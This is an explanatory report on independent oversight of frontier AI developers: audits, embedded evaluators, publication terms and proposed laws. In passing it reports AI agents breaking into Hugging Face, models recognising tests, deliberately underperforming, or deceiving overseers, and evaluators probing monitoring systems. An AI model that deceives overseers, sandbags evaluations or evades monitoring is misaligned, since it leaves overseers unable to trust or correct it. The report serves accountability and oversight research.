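# Who should audit AI developers' safety evaluations and incident disclosures, and what independent oversight exists

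## What is being checked, and what counts as an audit

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. Before they release a model, they test, for instance, whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives its users or ignores the limits they set. The companies pick most of these tests, run them, judge the results and write the public reports. They also hold the records of what their models do after release, so they largely decide what outsiders learn when something goes wrong.

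Pressure for an outside check grew after July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 29 September, executives of six technology companies signed a White House document in which they promised, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Auditors and evaluators do different jobs, and a company could keep this promise by working with either.

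### How developers test, and where they report

In the simplest evaluations, testers give a model a series of questions or scenarios and score its responses. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, some look for bad behaviour, and some examine the company's safety procedures instead of the model. Red-teaming is adversarial testing. Journalist Sweta Kumari's article *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes researchers who try to get past a model's safeguards with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning. Developers once did most of their safety checks shortly before launch. They now test during training and again after release, because today's models write and run code, use other software and hold long conversations, and a single question may not reveal their faults.

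Developers use the test results to decide whether to release a model. If a model turns out to be very good at biology, for example, the developer may train it to refuse certain requests and test it again before deciding.

The rules for that decision are in the developer's safety framework, a public document that lists the dangers the company tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a given threshold. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July and is the ninth since September 2023. One of its thresholds is a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as science undergraduates, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For such models Anthropic promises automatic filters on dangerous requests, controls on which users may bypass the filters, and defences against theft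 of the model. Anthropic will treat another threshold, for AI research, as met if its models could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace and automation is probably the cause. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and can rewrite it, so anyone who audits the company against the policy is using a standard that the company can change.

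Developers usually release a model with a system card, a report on the model's properties and test results. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) covers weapons, hacking, AI research, child safety, political even-handedness and how the model behaves when it operates a computer by itself. Anthropic treats the model as capable of helping with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. OpenAI's card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (7 October 2026), has chapters on attempts to talk the models out of their safeguards, health questions, invented facts, and whether the models obey restrictions and warnings.

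Anthropic also publishes broader Risk Reports, in which it compares its models' capabilities with its safeguards and argues that the remaining risk is worth running. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic relies on its August 2026 Risk Report for the view that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) is low. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, welcomed the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but added that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". Anthropic aims to have outsiders review them. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in who sits on the company's board, has had the power to request such a review and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's notes on the policy's revisions.

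### Evaluation practice and incident disclosure

Anyone checking a developer has two separate matters to examine. The first is evaluation practice, meaning whether the company ran the right tests, ran them well and reported them fully.

A developer can choose unsuitable tests. Kumari reports that Anthropic argued, in a paper of 13 November 2026, that tests built on a single prompt may miss how a model behaves in real situations. A user can gradually lead a model to an answer it would have refused at the outset. A developer can also run a good test badly. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), testers may underrate a model by giving it less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its eventual users will have. A newer problem is that models increasingly notice when they are being tested. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more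 signs of this than GPT-6 Astra had (the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the passage in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). If a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares what three developers published about their chemical and biological tests in spring 2025. All three had used versions of the same virology test. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave labelled margins of error but omitted human experts' scores, while the reports on Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 included the experts' scores but not the margins. None of the three gave sample questions, a full account of how testers had drawn out the model's best performance, or the result that would have changed the company's conclusion. These reports are old by the standards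 of the field, but in November 2026 Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, was still asking Anthropic what score on its biology tests would have crossed the threshold.

Fuller reports would help up to a point. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the reporting standard used for that comparison, acknowledges that a company can satisfy it even if the evaluations behind the report are highly flawed. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for organising published test results, has the same limit. A high score for completeness doesn't prove that the testing was thorough. Some of the relevant information exists only in the records of how people did the work, so someone has to read those records.

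Auditing incident disclosures differs from auditing evaluations because an incident, in which a system causes harm or acts outside its authorised limits, must first be noticed, whereas an evaluation is planned and leaves a file. The developer may miss an incident, report it late or understate its severity. Checking the incidents on a company's list is therefore easier than finding out what the list omits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related "completeness problem": an auditor who wants very high confidence must confirm that the company has shown every relevant system, training run and decision process, with nothing important held back. Counts of incidents can also differ widely. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according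 to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (November 2026). Testing that allegation would require access to OpenAI's records and an agreed definition of an incident.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

The vocabulary is unsettled, but Brundage and colleagues' definitions are clear and fit most uses. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. Verification is narrower and means confirming whether a specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, which then gives assurance that the organisation's information is accurate, that the organisation meets the relevant standards, or both. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues add that the auditor must be a third party with deep access to non-public information.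 Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies and would gain from a growing market for audits, though the definitions don't depend on that.

Suppose a company called Larkfield states in a system card that its new model scored 22% on a virology test, well below the 40% at which its safety framework calls for stronger safeguards, and that it had two incidents last quarter. An outside laboratory that runs its own virology test on the model and gets 35% has done an evaluation. The laboratory has learned something about the model but very little about whether Larkfield reported its score honestly. A reviewer who checks Larkfield's logs and confirms that the released model scored 22%, and that no unfavorable runs were left out, has verified a claim.

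An auditor starts with a standard, in this case Larkfield's framework, which requires testers to use a version of the model that no longer refuses dangerous requests. The auditor reads the logs, interviews the staff and finds that they used the ordinary version, which refused to answer a third of the questions. So the 22% figure is accurate, but the test broke Larkfield's own rules. The auditor then searches the monitoring records and finds a third incident listed among the software bugs.

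Most outside work on frontier models has been evaluation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists three kinds of outside assessment: independent teams test a model with their own methods, specialists try it on tasks from their own work and fill in surveys, and reviewers examine OpenAI's methods and evidence. The third kind comes closest to verification, and OpenAI used it for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter. Before releasing the model, OpenAI's staff retrained it to be as dangerous as they could make it, to learn what a malicious user might achieve. Few outsiders could afford to repeat the experiment, so reviewers examined the method and results instead. OpenAI changed its procedure in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. The review was useful, but it did not hold the company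 as a whole to a stated standard. Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025, though they counted one review among the first examples at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. In that review, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models.

### First, second and third parties

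Who does the checking also matters. Under the convention in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), an audit by Larkfield's own compliance team would be a first-party audit. If a hospital group bought Larkfield's model and sent a specialist to check whether it met the contract, that would be a second-party audit. A third-party audit is carried out by an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose, usually against existing standards.

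Not all writers on AI follow this usage. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) defines a third party as one that has no contract with the developer, so an auditor Larkfield pays is a second party. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also reserves "third party" for those the company does not hire, such as regulators and journalists. In *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), even another team inside Larkfield would count as a second party.

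The choice of definition changes how OpenAI's outside assessors are classified. OpenAI has them sign non-disclosure agreements and offers all of them compensation, which some decline. Under the no-contract definition they are second parties. Under the older convention they can be third parties, provided that they are independent in fact. The older usage is more practical for frontier AI, where few people see confidential evidence without signing an agreement, but it doesn't settle whether a given assessor is independent. *Auditing of AI* (2024) states a requirement that applies whichever label is used, which is that auditor and auditee must be operationally independent of each other, even when the auditor is a department of the same company.

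### Why publication alone cannot settle the matter

Developers could let outsiders see more of the evidence by publishing more of it, such as margins of error, which are not secret. Other material is harder to publish. Anthropic removes sensitive details from its Risk Reports, including some about its training methods, which competitors would want, and some about the organisations it works with, which may have their own confidential information to protect.

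Some evidence is itself dangerous. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes levels of detail a company might share about its internal testing, from bare assertions about the results to full reports and red-teaming transcripts. The fuller material helps outsiders catch wrong methods and misleading results. But a transcript proving that a model can explain a step in making a weapon also contains the explanation.

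Developers can use legitimate reasons for secrecy as cover for withholding information for bad reasons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 64% for openness about its results. The company had promised to publish information about its models while limiting hazards and protecting commercially sensitive details. The paper called for the company to set its redaction criteria in advance, so that it could not decide case by case what to leave out.

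Even a reader with every page would need expertise to assess the evidence. In November 2026 METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz thought this decision could not be reconciled with METR's figure, and he may well be right. But METR's estimate was for a different internal model, somewhat close to Mythos 5.2 in ability, and Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which it distinguishes from a doubling in researchers' productivity. Whether 1.9 is just under that threshold or has little bearing on it depends on what each side measured, and few members of the public could work that out.

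Other errors cannot be detected from the published document alone. Anthropic lowered one score in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 from 86.81% to 86.57% after an improved check flagged 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways. The correction is small, but a reader who had only the original percentage could not have made it.

In 2020, before the present controversy, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* proposed letting auditors examine developers' private material under secure conditions and judge whether the developers' claims are accurate. It acknowledged that developers have fair reasons to keep secrets, but warned that the same reasons tempt them to evade scrutiny. Under this arrangement, the public still cannot see the evidence and has to trust the auditor instead of the company.

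People disagree about who should hold that trust, and there are four main answers. The first is to build on the evaluators companies already invite in, with access close to an employee's. The second is to require developers by law to submit to private auditors. The third is to rely on government testing institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The fourth is to give public authorities the power to compel answers from unwilling companies. Some people combine these; Brundage and colleagues, for example, want private auditors under public supervision. The positions differ on whether an auditor can be independent of a company that chooses it, pays it or can withdraw its access, whether incidents come to light when no law requires companies to report them, and who would notice if the evaluators did poor work.

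## The case for evaluators the companies invite in

Anthropic and OpenAI want the public to trust outside experts whom the companies themselves choose and admit. In the newest form of this arrangement, embedded evaluators send staff to work inside the developer for a period and use its systems. AI companies present such evaluators as a guardrail that does not slow development, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

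AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own systems. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic proposes to show evaluators material it cannot publish and to have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. It wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does.

METR's recent work at Anthropic shows how inside access can produce findings that nobody could work out from public documents. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported a 1.7-fold speed-up in Anthropic's progress. METR's estimate of 1.9 was higher because it included data on models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

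Supporters also argue that the science is too young for fixed rules. In its November announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI pointed out that norms for embedded assessments "have yet to be standardized". A law passed now might lock in methods before anyone knows which ones work. This is a good reason to keep particular tests out of the law, but a weaker reason to have no legal duty at all, since a law could require an outside check and leave the methods open to revision.

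Finally, invited evaluators can start work sooner than most legislatures can act. METR's staff were working inside Anthropic about a month after the company's chief executive promised to admit embedded evaluators.

### From testing models to working inside the company

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, released in 2023. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit focused on the risks of powerful technologies, OpenAI reported that METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested its o3 model, alongside the American and British government institutes. These testers received both early versions and final release candidates.

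Outside groups examined whether GPT-5 could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. Some tested versions with fewer safeguards. OpenAI let others read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, because that reasoning may be the only evidence that the model deliberately did badly on a test.

The contracts gave OpenAI control over what testers could publish. Sample clauses that OpenAI published in November 2025 required testers to get its written approval before publishing anything. They also made the contract's terms, and whatever testers learned from an unreleased model, OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI said the purpose was to check reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR and Apollo, among others, did publish under these rules. But a company that approves reports for accuracy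 can hold up any report it believes is mistaken, even if the report is correct.

Evaluators then began to study the companies as well as the models. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In May it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research and published two versions of the review, the second of which anticipated changes to Anthropic's report.

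OpenAI tried something similar from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each placed one researcher inside the company to look for weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents. The researchers could study internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the computers OpenAI issued them never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive details. The researchers could not disclose those removals on their own, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

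A separate team, with two people from METR and one from another non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in all.

### The September promises and the White House Accord

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Among other things, he proposed bringing outside evaluators into the laboratories, and Anthropic committed to doing so.

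Sam Altman, his counterpart at OpenAI, made a matching pledge the same day. He promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, as quoted in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This presumably means evaluators would have roughly the same tools, documents and colleagues as the company's own safety researchers. METR similarly wrote in an October proposal that evaluators running experiments on unreleased models would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including access to the code that trains the models.

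The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains the promise of an outside auditor or evaluator, followed on 29 September. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as the six signatories. ITPro reports that OpenAI describes the promise as an agreement to independent assessments of its safety controls. Neither wording mentions employee-like access, a place inside the company or a right to publish. Under either wording, Google, Meta or xAI could keep its promise with a much more modest arrangement than the one Amodei and Altman had promised.

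When OpenAI announced its programme in November, it cited the Accord but not Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI may well be meeting its commitment under the Accord, but he takes the omission of the pledge as a sign that the company is retreating from it.

### Anthropic's terms

When Anthropic announced its scheme on 15 October, it set four conditions for a good evaluator, which are listed in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). An evaluator needs the expertise to notice when a test has gone wrong, for instance because a model is only pretending to share its developer's aims. It should be financially and operationally independent of the company and own no shares in it. It must be able to examine the model, how Anthropic trained it and how the safeguards work. It must also be free to publish its observations.

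Anthropic does not yet offer all of this to everyone. It is building three tiers of access:

- **First tier:** Evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is here, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report.
- **Second tier:** Evaluators see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, meaning that it can have material removed before publication, but the evaluators can challenge these in public.
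- **Third tier:** Evaluators have similar publication rights and employee-like access. METR is the only one so far.

SecureBio lacks the full freedom to publish that Anthropic's own fourth condition calls for. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. It is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

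Six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on preventing misalignment. Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture are off limits.

METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, which according to UA.News include the same three kinds of material. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. Because METR can report on incidents and practices, its work could be much closer to an audit than a test of a finished model is.

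Anthropic initially wanted different terms. CNA reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that a person familiar with the talks told Reuters Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR publicly asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

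Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a cybersecurity company, thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, while six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

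The Hugging Face investigation supports his point. Its three researchers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. METR's six researchers have more time, but they must cover a whole company.

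### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced on 16 November, describes a programme with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own task and terms.

Apollo, which studies whether models deceive the people in charge of them, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that hard tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Under the conditions Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

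The rule on interviews is stricter. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had failed for a week, for example, Apollo could not publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI also selects the staff whom Apollo may interview, and can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

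Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will study the tests OpenAI uses to look for deception and manipulation in its models, in a six-week pilot beginning in early December. Transluce sets out the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce is taking no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment.

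Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because an internal model may be more capable than any model on sale and no outsider can test it independently. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings and can hear disputes over access and redactions.

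METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR can choose its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on an agreement about its scope. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the first assessment is narrower than the survey METR had proposed.

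Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and OpenAI says the main audience for this work is its own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he has a point. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but public scrutiny is not its main purpose.

| Evaluator and host | Task and time | Access | Publication |
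|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices; six staff | Internal tools and staff much as for Anthropic's own risk teams; no customer data, privileged material or model architecture | No veto; redactions in narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | More limited than METR's | Needs Anthropic's approval |
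| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers; six staff for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run; a second assessment still under discussion | Saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's general protocols on publication and disclosure periods |
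| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Own report, with redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

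### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise

Transluce, which agreed to the terms of its access and has no obvious reason to criticize them, says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects in WXPR's report that the scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. She worries because evaluators rely on employees to tell them what they have missed. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list approaches its team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with doubts about a safety test may be reluctant to voice them if the company must hear about the conversation first. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

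Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say over so much of what assessors examine. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these talks were happening at all, given Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

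Mowshowitz makes perhaps the most important criticism, that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. In the terms set out earlier, the projects are evaluations and reviews of method, not audits of the company. He still welcomes them as useful work by credible groups that OpenAI let in voluntarily.

OpenAI replied, in a statement to NPR carried by WXPR, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the access was deep and covered the tools and models that matter most for the key safety claims.

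OpenAI, like other developers, also reasonably fears that evaluators' staff could take its secrets to a rival. That justifies screening the people who come in. But the lack of an industry standard is a poor excuse for the rest, because Altman himself had supplied a standard, what an employee gets, and Anthropic had come much closer to it a month earlier.

The promise of deeper access will be easy enough to check. OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover more models and include information on how test results affect decisions to release them.

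### What evaluators have published from inside

Evaluators who worked inside both companies have already published, though under different terms from those in the table. On 22 October, METR and Redwood released the summary of their summer pilot at OpenAI. They had found several new weaknesses in the monitoring system. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

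Two days earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had given METR's view of another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new scheme, and they relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. This is to Anthropic's credit, but readers would probably never hear of a review that a company vetoed, so they can learn little from a published one about how often companies use this power.

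METR's most substantial publication came on 5 November. Its researchers had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, using interviews and data on training, computing power and unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic's progress was nearly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though both figures were very uncertain. In informal Slack polls, employees had guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees had given them little thought and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by as much.

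In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An invited evaluator therefore publicly questioned its host's judgement while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares on the stock market.

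However, readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would add to the risk that worried METR. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, so the episode was a weak test of how Anthropic would treat a report it strongly disliked.

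McCandlish described this work as separate from the embedded programme. The October terms should make it harder for Anthropic to remove so much, because an explanation of why research is speeding up is not customer data or legal advice, and only part of it would concern a model's design. If METR's next report has equally large gaps, METR will be free to say whether it thinks they were justified.

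## The case for private auditors required by law

The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI all depend on the companies' consent. No statute requires Anthropic to keep giving METR access, and OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more access. Developers with the most to hide have little reason to let auditors in.

Supporters of compulsory audits want the law to require AI developers to use private auditors, which can pay staff more than a government department can and change their tests without waiting for a new regulation. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this approach to legislators, also opposes writing fixed test methods into statute.

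The general idea of outside auditing has wide support. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, named it among the measures that both large developers and safety advocates favour. There is much less agreement on what an auditor should judge and what should happen after a bad report.

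### What a full audit would cover

The most detailed design comes from Brundage and colleagues, who want auditors to examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as a model pursuing the wrong goal; theft of models or user data; and harms that emerge from widespread use, such as addiction to AI. For each, the auditor would hold the company to its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

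They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can pass every test and still be dangerous if its developer stores it on badly protected computers or ignores its own safety staff. A company can also do harm with a model it never releases. Depending on the audit, auditors might need to interview staff and examine the model's internals, the training process, management records and the company's use of computing power. To protect its secrets, the company could show the most sensitive files to only a few auditors, on its own premises.

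The auditors would choose their own measures, though the company could correct factual errors. Its board and executives would receive the full report, and outsiders might get a summary or a redacted version. Each finding would lapse once the facts behind it changed. If an auditor approved the safeguards on Larkfield's model in March and Larkfield replaced the model in April, the March finding would no longer apply. Automated checks would track the parts of a system that change daily, and a major release or serious incident would prompt a new review.

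To spread auditing, Brundage and colleagues recommend audit requirements in government purchasing and clearer rules on insurance for AI risks, rather than relying on a general legal duty. A developer that sold little to governments and insured itself could ignore both measures, but a law requiring audits would still cover it.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion with very different degrees of certainty. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with the auditor relying less on the company's own claims at each higher level.

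AAL-1 is the best that current practice achieves. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can vouch mainly for a particular system. At Larkfield, such an auditor might confirm the 22% virology score from logs that Larkfield selected. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report was an early example of an AAL-1 audit.

At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public material, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole organisation. The auditor might ask Larkfield for the logs of every virology test, including those Larkfield had not mentioned, and search the monitoring records for unreported incidents. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

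The two highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An AAL-3 auditor would make even fewer assumptions; at Larkfield, it might test whether the logs were complete. An AAL-4 auditor could rule out significant deception, even if Larkfield had kept a second set of records. Brundage and colleagues want companies, governments and philanthropists to pay for the research that would make such audits possible.

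Higher levels would presumably take longer too. METR's study of just the pace of Anthropic's research took about eleven weeks, and an AAL-2 audit of the whole company would need more time or a much larger team.

### State laws and the European code

Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Under its law, SB 315, auditors will check compliance with the state's frontier AI safeguards from 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in negotiations over the bill, so neither can easily call the audit requirement unworkable.

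New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent audit requirement. It requires safety disclosures and incident reports and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. California's SB 53 also relies on published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

Two other Californian bills, both from 2025, took different approaches. SB 813, as first drafted, would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would gain a defence against lawsuits over injuries or damage its model caused. That is a strong incentive to get certified, but if the certifier made a mistake, the injured person could be left to bear the cost.

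Under AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, auditors would have to enrol with a state agency and would face restrictions on taking jobs with companies they had audited. The public would also have a way to report auditors' misconduct. The bill would not require developers to hire auditors, so it would be useful mainly alongside a law like Illinois's.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. A signatory can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether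 the risk is acceptable. After release, signatories also give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

Most of this is evaluation, so an outside tester could satisfy the Code without checking whether the company had followed its own safety framework.

### The FRONTIER Act's two checks

The most ambitious American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a graduate degree in AI, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the bill's rules the strongest yet proposed at the federal level.

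The bill covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and their duties grow with their size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion. Large developers would need an annual audit of compliance, and very large ones would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards are good enough.

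| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Large and very large | Very large only |
| Question | Has the developer substantially followed its own safety framework? | Do its framework, management, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
| Who does the work | A competent third party; no licence needed | An independent verification organisation with a licence from the Commerce Department |
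| Frequency | Every year | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
| Start | Within a year of the bill becoming law | Within a year of the department licensing the first organisation with room for a client |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which then publishes a redacted copy | The developer and the department at the same time; the developer then publishes a redacted copy |

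Compliance auditors would have a right to access all the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. The developer could forbid them to copy documents or take notes, and could require them to do all their reading on its premises. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the audit's result.

The bill is less clear about how much of this audit the government would see. One clause gives officials a redacted copy, while another requires the developer to send the Commerce Department an unredacted version of anything it publishes with redactions. Congress would need to settle which clause governs.

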